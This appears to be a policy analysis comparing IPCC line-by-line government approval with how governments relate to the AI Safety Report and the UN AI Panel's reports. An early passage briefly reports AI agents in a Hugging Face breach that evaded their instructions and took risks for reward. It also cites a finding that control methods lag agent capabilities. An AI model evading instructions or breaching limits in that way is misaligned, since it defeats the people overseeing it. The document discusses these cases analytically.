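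The panel's treatment of jobs supports their complaint. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, then cites Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the contrast as evidence that the effects of the same technology can vary with a country's institutions. That may be right, since Danish and American labour markets differ greatly. But the US figure covers only young workers in certain jobs, and the panel does not say whether the Danish data do too. The studies may also have used different methods, or one of them may be wrong. Economists still dispute how much of the fall in hiring of young Americans, if any, is due to AI. The panel chose one explanation and presented an unresolved question as a finding.

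The panel did better in September, when it acknowledged the split over extinction, but three of the same critics were still dissatisfied. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel treated the breach at Hugging Face mainly as a failure of the model, when it should have focused on the company that built and tested the model. The panel wrote, for example, that the agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues think we can learn nothing about intentions from a language model's text, because the text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context. The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, not to imply a humanlike mind.

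A probability or a confidence label would not settle this dispute, because both sides could accept the same account of what the agents did and still disagree about whether to look for the cause in the training methods or in the company's decisions. Both explanations could be true, since a company can be careless with a system that has learned to evade its instructions. The panel could have given each explanation a paragraph and shown what evidence would favour one over the other. Tucker and colleagues treat it as settled that such systems have no intentions, although researchers and philosophers still argue over what "intention" means for a machine.

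There is a good case for keeping the message simple. *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), published by The Global Observatory, describes technical consensus as a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI's harms. A minister may read only the summary, and giving every objection equal space there can make a well-supported finding seem as likely to be wrong as right. Governments and companies that want to avoid action could also quote any recorded dissent, however weak.

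Governments can act before scientists agree, though. They signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They could act because they had enough evidence of the danger, and they tightened the agreement as more evidence came in. Tucker and colleagues similarly argue that governments can hold AI companies liable for their conduct without first agreeing on the risk of catastrophe.

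The panel can keep its message simple without hiding its disagreements. A short summary could mention only the disputes that would affect a decision and leave the details to the chapters. On jobs, the panel could have written that early studies disagree about whether AI has reduced employment. A labour minister would then know not to base a retraining programme on the American figure alone.

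## Does line-by-line approval strengthen or weaken the science?

At the IPCC, government delegates and scientists settle the final wording of a summary together. Many delegates also negotiate for their countries under the UN climate convention, so they know which sentences another country might quote against them. Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that governments cannot easily disown findings they have agreed to, and that delegates' questions make the text clearer. Critics argue that governments use the process to weaken or remove findings they dislike, and that large delegations have an unfair advantage.

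Much of what outsiders know about these sessions comes from two researchers who have watched them. De Pryck combines observation with participants' published accounts. Hannah Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* also draws on IPCC documents and on interviews from 2010 to 2023.

### How a sentence gets through the session

The draft summary appears on a screen at the front of the hall, with the section under discussion highlighted. Before delegates respond, that section's authors explain what they have changed since governments last commented and point to the evidence in the full report. Hughes found that nearly every delegation has an opinion on the opening paragraph, because commenting on it takes no specialist knowledge, and that three or four sentences can take hours. Experienced chairs allow this because delegates who feel the chair listened to them early on are easier to hurry later.

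Delegates have to object in the IPCC's own terms, arguing that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced or irrelevant to policy, that it prescribes policy, or that it breaks the rules of procedure. Delegates use some of these arguments to disguise national interests, but De Pryck judges that most comments make the summary clearer and that some give authors a needed "reality check" on abstract statements.

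In a huddle or a contact group, the delegates who object ask the authors what a term means and try other wordings. The authors may step outside to redraft, check the literature or call colleagues who wrote the chapter. Delegates sometimes send a photograph of the new wording to their capital or call a minister. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on these smaller meetings, so the public learns less about the most disputed sentences than about the others.

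The new wording then goes back to the main room, where any delegation can object again. In 1995 the Saudi delegation missed a meeting at which authors and other delegates agreed on a text, and then raised a series of objections to it. Ben Santer, the lead author, lost his temper. The Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia gave way once it faced being the only country named in a footnote. A very small delegation may miss such a meeting because it has too few people.

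### What authors can refuse

Authors can usually block a change to the summary that contradicts their chapters, but they have much less power to prevent deletions. If some governments reject a sentence and the authors reject a weaker version, the session can drop the sentence, and the rest of the summary is still accurate.

Authors can threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which Broome says "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed on a text the next day. Authors can't do this often, and it works only if governments think they mean it.

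Two disputes from 2007 show how much the approval session can matter. China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for example by removing "very", but the published summary kept the word. At that year's session on climate impacts, a lead author reportedly walked out after objections from the same two countries lowered the stated certainty of another finding, although accounts differ.

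### What governments change

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the draft that governments received for written comment with the approved version for each of the eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%.

The researchers then classified all 886 changes to one summary, the 2014 one on climate impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the session opened, and the other 288 came during the session. The researchers recorded up to two purposes for each change. Clarity, scientific rigour and explanation made up half of the purposes recorded for the earlier changes. Policy relevance, fuller lists of examples, explanation, emphasis and balance made up 61% of those recorded for changes during the session.

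Most of the rewriting took place while the authors still controlled the text. They made those changes after reading governments' written comments, so governments influenced more than just the third of the changes that came later.

Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary. The team therefore knew why people had made each change, but had some reason to judge the changes favourably. Field has called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The categories are also so broad that a change made for "policy relevance" could be a useful example for a farming ministry or a phrase that protects a negotiating position.

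The evidence on clarity is mixed. Mach and colleagues applied a standard test based on word and sentence length to the eight summaries and found that half became easier to read. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* argues, partly from one author's experience as a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, that repeated rounds of comments make authors avoid clear statements. The test results do not support this as a general rule, but a test of word and sentence length cannot detect short sentences that avoid the point.

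Their figures for politically sensitive passages are more revealing:

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (physical science, 2013) | 132 | 217 |
| Cumulative emissions (physical science, 2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Decadal variability and the "hiatus" in warming (physical science, 2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic impacts (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 |
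| Box on the climate convention's objective (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective (Synthesis Report, 2014) | 156 | 0 |

Most of these passages grew, which could mean either more explanation or more caveats. One finding that survived strong opposition concerned the "carbon budget", the idea that the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit largely determines how much the planet warms. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. The summary's authors had heard rumours of the objections and prepared for them. Governments accepted the finding, and the approved passage was almost twice as long as the original.

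The two large losses were different because both passages dealt directly with what governments were negotiating at the time, and governments could remove them without making the summary inaccurate.

### The figures that disappeared in 2014

The best-known loss is from the summary on mitigation that governments approved in April 2014. The draft included figures showing emissions by country income group. These were sensitive because they drew attention to the fast-growing emissions of countries that had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The protocol had set targets only for developed countries, based on a list drawn up in 1992. By 2014 governments were negotiating the agreement they would adopt in Paris in 2015, and some developed countries wanted to replace this division.

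Hughes compares the written comments in which governments had already stated their positions. One government, whose position matched that of developed countries, complained that the summary left out the role of Asian coal in driving up global emissions. China objected that the summary concentrated on 2000 to 2010, neglected longer trends and took no account of population. In another comment, the authors were asked to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions in developing countries.

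Each of these complaints had some basis, because how large a country's contribution looks depends on whether one counts emissions since 1850 or since 2000, and total emissions or emissions per person. No single chart could show all of this, and any chart would make some countries look worse than others.

A contact group met over three days but failed to agree, and governments then removed the figures and the related paragraphs. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten panels that sorted countries by region or income. The summary still grew by 27%, so its length doesn't show what governments took out. The data remained in the full report, which governments accepted without negotiating each line.

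That July, report authors published competing accounts of the episode in the journal Science. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) covered them for a wider audience. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi treated the episode as a sign that approval fails on politically charged questions. They wanted to give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments have less chance to tone down.

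Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that the way the authors presented the data had political implications of its own, so politics had not simply intruded on science. They thought the session had failed to find a presentation that countries with very different interests could accept. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx argued that facts and values are hard to separate in this field. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the possible routes, and governments to navigators, who choose among them.

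Dubash and colleagues explain well why governments objected. But if the problem was that one grouping favoured one side, the session could have printed the figures both by income and by the Kyoto list, or both in total and per person. Instead, the summary left them out. The critics were right about the result, even if the original figures were less neutral than the critics implied.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and a leading author of the chapter on international cooperation, made a related complaint after governments cut that part of the summary by two-thirds. Stavins protested in a letter to the organisers and published it on a personal blog with the deleted text. In the small meetings, Stavins wrote, delegates "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances in international negotiations" (quoted by Hughes). Stavins accepted that the delegates were doing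 their jobs, but those jobs gave them a conflict of interest. The IPCC requires its authors to disclose such conflicts, while a delegate from an oil-exporting country can openly defend that country's interest in oil.

Similar disputes continued at the 2022 session on mitigation, where Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits such a sentence to emissions that nobody captures, which leaves room for continued use of fossil fuels. The session's summary grew from 31 pages to 53. In 2023 Finland wanted the summary of the Synthesis Report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The approved text correctly attributes global warming to greenhouse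 gas emissions, but it is less direct than Finland's proposal about where most of them come from.

### Unequal delegations

The critics are also right that governments do not take part equally. Hughes examined attendance at the sessions where governments approved each Synthesis Report. Of the 177 countries that came to at least one, 104 typically sent a single delegate and only 42 attended every session.

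Hughes also counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each country in its reports on the three working group sessions of the sixth assessment. The European Union and its members accounted for 24% of the recorded interventions, India for 15%, Saudi Arabia for 11% and the United States for 9%. About 30 countries made most of the interventions. The count doesn't show whether delegates got what they wanted, and it misses most of what happened in the smaller meetings.

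Small delegations can still take an active part. India sent fewer than three people on average to the Synthesis Report sessions and Japan sent 15, yet India spoke far more often at the working group sessions. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the recorded interventions, often to support the authors or to defend references to the 1.5°C limit. Saint Kitts and Nevis brought four delegates to the Synthesis Report session, three of them from Climate Analytics, a research institute.

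Without approval sessions, these countries would probably have less influence. In the fifth and sixth assessments, 60% of the people who drafted the summaries came from 14 countries, and a third came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. A Caribbean island state with no author on the drafting team can still speak in the plenary. Unequal capacity is therefore a better reason to help small delegations than to abolish approval.

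Written comments would not solve the problem either. In an IPCC survey, about 32% of the developing and transition countries that replied had not organised a national review of any report from the third or fourth assessment, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Only 19 developing and transition countries replied, and Hughes suspects the true share without a review was higher.

### Whether governments stand by what they approve

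In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit that governments had approved the latest assessment and so had "full ownership of its contents". The 2018 special report on warming of 1.5°C was a hard test of this claim.

The United States, under President Trump, joined the consensus on the summary. De Pryck reports that it then asked for the meeting's record to state that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report because they feared others would use it to demand faster emissions cuts. The conference welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

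All four governments had taken part in a process that was supposed to make them accept the findings as their own. But they later objected mainly to the political use of the report, and they did not stop others from using it. In 2021 the Glasgow Climate Pact, which every party to the Paris Agreement had to accept, repeated the report's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C means cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. A government that had agreed to this number in an IPCC session would have found it awkward to call it unscientific in Glasgow.

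It is harder to show that approval was the reason. The climate convention had asked for the report, so negotiators were already waiting for it. They have also used findings that no government approved line by line. A box in the full mitigation report of 2007 suggested how developed and developing countries might share out emissions cuts. Governments had accepted that volume without approving each line, but the box still shaped the discussion at the Bali climate conference that year, according to research that Hughes describes. Negotiators ultimately rejected the approach. Approval may make a finding harder to dispute, but negotiators can take up a finding without it.

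A government can approve a summary without its country's politicians knowing what it contains. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British members of parliament underestimated how soon global emissions must peak, although UK delegates had approved the summaries that set this out.

### The timetable dispute

Governments can also withhold consent over the timetable, as the long argument over when to publish the seventh assessment shows. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in time for the 2028 stocktake. China and others are resisting, arguing that more time would ease the burden of reviewing drafts and allow more countries to take part.

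IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* observed after the October 2025 plenary that both sides in the dispute over the schedule say they want to include developing countries. The countries that want a slower schedule have a point, because a small ministry needs time to read three very long reports before negotiating their summaries. But late reports would be less useful to the small and poor countries that asked for them by 2028.

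In October 2026 a contact group in Addis Ababa reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

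The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under every option only the volume on physical science would arrive before then. The first two options would deliver the other volumes before the climate conference at the end of that year, when ministers are due to complete the stocktake. The countries in favour of speed would therefore gain less than "in time for the stocktake" suggests, though ministers could still use the reports in the final negotiations.

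Governments could not choose among the four, and the disagreement spread to the budget. Saudi Arabia had warned in March that putting off the timetable risked meaning that "the budget would not be approved", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. By October, some countries were objecting to budget proposals because they thought the figures favoured a particular timetable. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, pointed out that without an approved budget, the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has.

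On 4 December, governments agreed only a partial budget for 2027. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called it a "severe compromise", Carbon Brief reported. More than 30 African countries had warned that they would struggle to join an online meeting because of poor internet connections and unreliable electricity. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries took part. A consensus decision looks less inclusive when so many governments could not be there to object.

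Governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March 2027, which may already be too late for the faster options. In April 2026, Skea said the reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a schedule before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief. Each meeting without a decision therefore helps the countries that want later publication, even if they don't persuade the others.

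Line-by-line approval did not cause this dispute. The plenary would control the timetable and the budget even if scientists had the final word on the summaries. But governments ask for more time partly because they will have to approve the text. India, China and Saudi Arabia all agreed to the sixth assessment's summaries, and that has not stopped them from obstructing the next assessment.

### The US withdrawal

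In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC and the UN climate convention, along with dozens of other international bodies.

The United States had been closely involved in the IPCC from the start. Its delegates had approved the summaries of all six assessments, under presidents of both parties. None of this created a legal duty to stay, to pay or to act on the findings. At most, it made leaving politically harder, which did not deter the Trump administration.

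A government that dislikes the findings also loses influence over the summaries by leaving. If the United States stays away, it cannot ask for a caveat or block a sentence in the seventh assessment's summaries, and the remaining governments can approve them without it. A future US administration could then dismiss those summaries on the grounds that the United States never agreed to them. That argument would be harder to make about the sixth assessment's summaries, because US delegates helped word them.

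## What have governments actually endorsed in the AI reports?

No government has approved any of the text of the AI Safety Report or of anything the UN AI Panel has published. Governments advise on the AI Safety Report through nominees, and they appointed the UN panel's members. Supporters of both still cite this backing from countries as a reason to trust the findings. How good a reason it is depends on what those countries agreed to.

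### What "backed by 30 countries" means

The Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 AI Safety Report gave Bengio and colleagues only technical feedback, and a nominee's advice does not commit the government that chose the nominee. The announcement of the report, which PR Newswire carried, therefore overstated the panel's role by calling the report "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Some news coverage also overstated it by describing the countries themselves as the backers. The report lists nominees from 29 countries, and the total passes 30 only with the European Union, the OECD and the UN.

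The 2025 edition drew on experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Governments' part in each edition was as follows:

| | Interim report (2024) | First edition (2025) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
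| Nominated advisers | Yes | Yes, including one from the United States | Yes, but the final list has none from the United States |
| Comments on drafts | Yes, and Ireland's nominee recorded a dissent | Yes | Yes, including comments from the United States |
| Government approval of the text | No | No | No |

Governments gave the Bletchley mandate before writing began, so it shows that they wanted such a report, not that they agreed with its findings. Commenting on a draft involves a government more directly with the text, but a government can comment and still reject the result.

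Ministers came nearest to endorsing the 2026 edition in its forewords. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, praised the report's "robust, evidence-based analysis" and called it an essential tool for policymakers. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, agreed with one of the report's general conclusions, that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature. He also called for fair access to computing power and data, an Indian priority. Both ministers had reasons to praise the report, since the UK had commissioned it and India was about to host the summit that would showcase it. Their praise doesn't commit any of the other 27 countries.

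A government can also welcome a report after publication. Diplomats take even that word seriously, and at Katowice they disputed whether to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. But a government can welcome a report for being useful or on time without accepting its findings.

### The US refusal of 2026

The United States supported the 2025 edition, which named the Department of Commerce among its participants. That edition came out little more than a week after President Trump took office, so most of the work was done under President Biden. The list of nominees that the UK published in July 2025 still included an American, but the list in the second edition, seven months later, did not.

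Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final 2026 edition, though he said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions. The published report has no page of government signatures, so "sign" presumably meant agreeing to be listed as a participating country. Bengio expressed mild regret, saying that it is best for as many countries as possible to agree on the science of AI.

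The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and the administration does not appear to have given a reason since. Officials may have disliked something in the text, or the refusal may have followed from a general policy. The administration had announced its withdrawal from dozens of international bodies, including the IPCC, weeks earlier. On 20 February, 17 days after the report came out, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as AFP (2026) reported. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this rejection as part of the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty".

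The general policy is the more likely explanation, but it doesn't fit perfectly. The AI Safety Report governs nothing and recommends no policies, and a government opposed to the project would have had little reason to comment on drafts. If the team had published the American comments, outsiders could see whether officials had objected to particular findings.

The refusal did not stop publication. At the IPCC, a dissatisfied government can delay approval of a sentence, but it has to defend its objection before the authors and other governments. The United States could try to influence the AI Safety Report in private and then keep its name off it without explaining itself.

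American experts stayed involved. Nine of the 33 writers apart from Bengio work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all reviewed a draft. The report therefore lost little expertise, but other governments can no longer be told that the country with most of the leading AI developers accepts it as a shared account of the evidence.

### The negotiation of resolution 79/325

At the UN, the 2025 dispute over nominations was part of a larger argument about how close governments should be to the scientists. Developing countries also wanted governments to be able to guide the panel on administration and governance, an arrangement Oweke calls a "tenuous link". Countries of the global north would not accept this, though it would have given governments far less power than they have at the IPCC, where the plenary controls the rules and summaries.

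An assessment needs both acceptance by governments and independence from them, and each side was protecting one of these. Governments are more likely to accept a body that responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances, and many developing countries had little say in earlier discussions of AI, which took place in smaller groups such as the G7. But a panel that takes guidance from governments may hesitate to publish findings they dislike. The developing countries won concessions on nominations and regional balance, but they did not get a link to the panel's work.

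The resolution also left the rules of procedure to the panel's leaders, so governments agreed to create a scientific body without knowing how it would review drafts or settle disagreements.

Governments adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, but developing countries and the European Union explained their support differently. According to the UN record of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the developing countries' bloc), said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", but that this should not be mistaken for giving up its core priorities, especially helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

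The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. It was following the agenda, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against. A few weeks later, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

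Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) credited the UN with achieving "full consensus" but described the panel and the Dialogue as mostly powerless. Their lack of power may have made consensus easier to reach. Consensus in the General Assembly means that no country asked for a vote, and a country can have many reasons for not asking.

### The vote on the members

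The United States asked for a vote on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 nominees. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN record. The representative wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate anything, so this objection applies better to what a UN forum might later do with the panel's findings. The objection was also not about the quality of the panel's science, because the panel had not yet met.

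Governments that supported the panel wanted different things from it. The British representative said trust in the panel's independence and rigour would be essential. She or he urged members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. In effect, the UK was asking the members to set rules that governments had left out of the resolution. China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. Iran's representative said that developing countries must have a voice and receive impartial scientific guidance.

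Although Ukraine abstained, its representative supported the panel and objected instead to the member Russia had nominated. Ukraine also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel, which Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea supported too. Several close allies thus publicly disagreed with the United States. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote. According to the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the bloc had always wanted a transparent and merit-based selection, and it welcomed the Secretary-General's list.

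The 117 governments voted for a list of panel members more than four months before the panel published anything, so the vote can't be evidence that they agree with the Preliminary Report. The United Nations states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The vote does give the panel a formal standing that the AI Safety Report's writers lack, since no assembly of governments appointed them.

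Governments can still try to influence the panel. On 19 June, less than two weeks before the report came out, India's ambassador to the UN publicly told the two co-chairs that the panel should keep strictly to its mandate, stay out of political negotiation and avoid prescribing policy (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The ambassador also asked the panel to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI. The request was legitimate, since the resolution covers opportunities as well as risks. But "equal attention" is a judgement about emphasis, and scientists might reasonably give risks more space if the evidence on them were much stronger or more urgent.

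### How states received the July report

The panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The UN releases the panel's assessments to all member states at the same time, which is fair to small countries, but governments had only five days to study this report before the meeting. IPCC delegates, by contrast, have usually commented on a draft months before they discuss the final version.

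Most of the world's governments were present when the panel's co-chairs presented the findings, although counts of attendance vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

The European Union's representative, Roberto Viola, was the most supportive of the panel's purpose and spoke of the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, whose remarks emphasised AI adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States had called the forum an overreach five months earlier but still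 took part, though not at a high level.

Governments also differed from most other groups over which subjects mattered most. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. The panel had covered both subjects. It reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, and that reliable methods for controlling AI agents are falling behind what the agents can do. Governments of countries with almost no computing power have an obvious reason to find the first finding more pressing.

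Human rights, one of the seven areas covered by the panel's findings, also divided governments. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the developing countries' bloc, Türkiye or Japan, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the same developing countries' bloc in February, which shows that a bloc's statement is a poor guide to what each member thinks. The statements were about AI governance in general, so omitting human rights does not mean rejecting what the panel wrote about them.

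The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, published their summary in September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. The point about divides is close to the panel's argument that countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. Controlling AI agents is not among the four, although Secretary-General Guterres had listed safety and red lines among the priorities in Geneva, according to IISD.

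The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ambassadors' acknowledgement that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their summary records what two chairs observed over two days and doesn't commit any government to the panel's findings.

Governments will have a better opportunity to take a position in 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May. They must also lead consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance for the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Governments could include the panel's findings in those understandings or agree on general priorities without mentioning the findings.

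### Laws that have used the reports

Few uses of either report in law or policy are documented, and the best evidence comes from a closed discussion in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarized without naming the speakers. According to the summary, the incident-reporting provisions of California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, cover four categories of risk and draw on the AI Safety Report and a separate report that California had commissioned. Participants also noted that the AI Safety Report's three broad categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how people there track risks.

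In both cases, lawmakers seem to have borrowed a way of sorting risks. This is useful because a law that requires companies to report incidents has to define which incidents count, and similar definitions help regulators compare reports. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. But a legislator can adopt the category of "malfunctions" without accepting the report's view of how likely or severe any malfunction is.

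Of the two governments known to have used the AI Safety Report, China had nominated an adviser to the Expert Advisory Panel, while California had nominated nobody and had no formal part in the report. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, the same month the US federal government told the Security Council that it opposed multilateral AI governance. California's use of the report suggests that lawmakers don't need to have endorsed a report to use it, but two cases are too few to show that endorsement makes no difference. SB 53 also predates the American refusal to back the 2026 edition, so it can't show whether that refusal has made American lawmakers less willing to use the report.

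The UN AI Panel's report came out only five months ago, and its main documented use so far has been as material for the Dialogue. Some participants in the July discussion thought it had helped the UN look beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the debate in Geneva abstract, with no clear next step.

The Trump administration has acted on some of the risks that both reports describe. In May 2026 a centre within the Department of Commerce, which took part in the 2025 edition, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month a State Department official said the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world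 harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). These accounts don't connect the measures to either report, but the measures show that a government can refuse to back an assessment and still take some of the same risks seriously.

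## Should AI assessments adopt government approval?

When governments created the UN AI Panel in 2025, they gave themselves no say over what it writes. They can revisit that choice at the General Assembly's 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Researchers have proposed alternatives ranging from a council of governments that votes on the wording to a process that leaves governments out.

### A council of governments

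While governments were still negotiating the panel's terms, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a three-layer structure in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (AIGI is the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University's Martin School). Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impact on economies and societies, access to it, and its use for sustainable development. Each group would report twice a year, and an Expert Committee of 15 to 20 scientists would combine the results into an annual report. Committee members could not work for a government or a company, or earn significant consulting fees from one, but each working group could include up to three people with industry ties.

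Governments would sit on an Advisory Council of 40 countries, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms. The Council would approve the Secretary-General's list of experts and each year's report. The scientists' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the Council voted to change it, and any member could add a dissenting footnote. The Council would try to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough, which would be 27 votes if all 40 countries voted.

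Morse and colleagues expect a report to get more publicity and affect policy more if governments support it and have some influence over it. They prefer voting to the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report leaves no time for a long deadlock. They compare the footnotes to the reservations that countries attach to treaties.

Their precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 countries approves updates to safety standards, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council of 36 countries appoints its expert commission. Neither is a close match, because safety standards are rules, which countries can reasonably settle by majority. Whether a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact, and a vote by governments doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

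A government that fails to win 27 votes for an amendment could still offer its support in the final vote in return for the wording it wanted, because it needs only 13 allies to block the whole report. If 27 countries want a change, the scientists cannot stop it, whereas IPCC authors can usually block wording that contradicts their chapters. Readers would have some protection, because the Council would not vote on the working groups' reports and anyone could compare them with the annual report.

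### One sentence under three procedures

In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Suppose a government with a large AI industry wanted to replace "are lacking" with "are improving". Both statements could be true, but the second would suit an AI developer much better.

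Under the UN AI Panel's current procedure, the government would have no formal chance to change the sentence. The 40 members agreed on the report among themselves, and any member who disliked the sentence could rely on the disclaimer that nobody had to endorse every point. The government could complain at the Global Dialogue, but only after the report was published.

Under the design by Morse and colleagues, the sentence would first appear in the working group's report on capabilities and risks, and the Expert Committee would repeat it in the annual report. The government would then propose its amendment to the Council. If 15 countries supported the amendment, the sentence would stay, and the government could add a footnote stating that methods were improving. If 27 countries supported it, the wording in the annual report would change to "are improving", even if every scientist on the committee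 objected.

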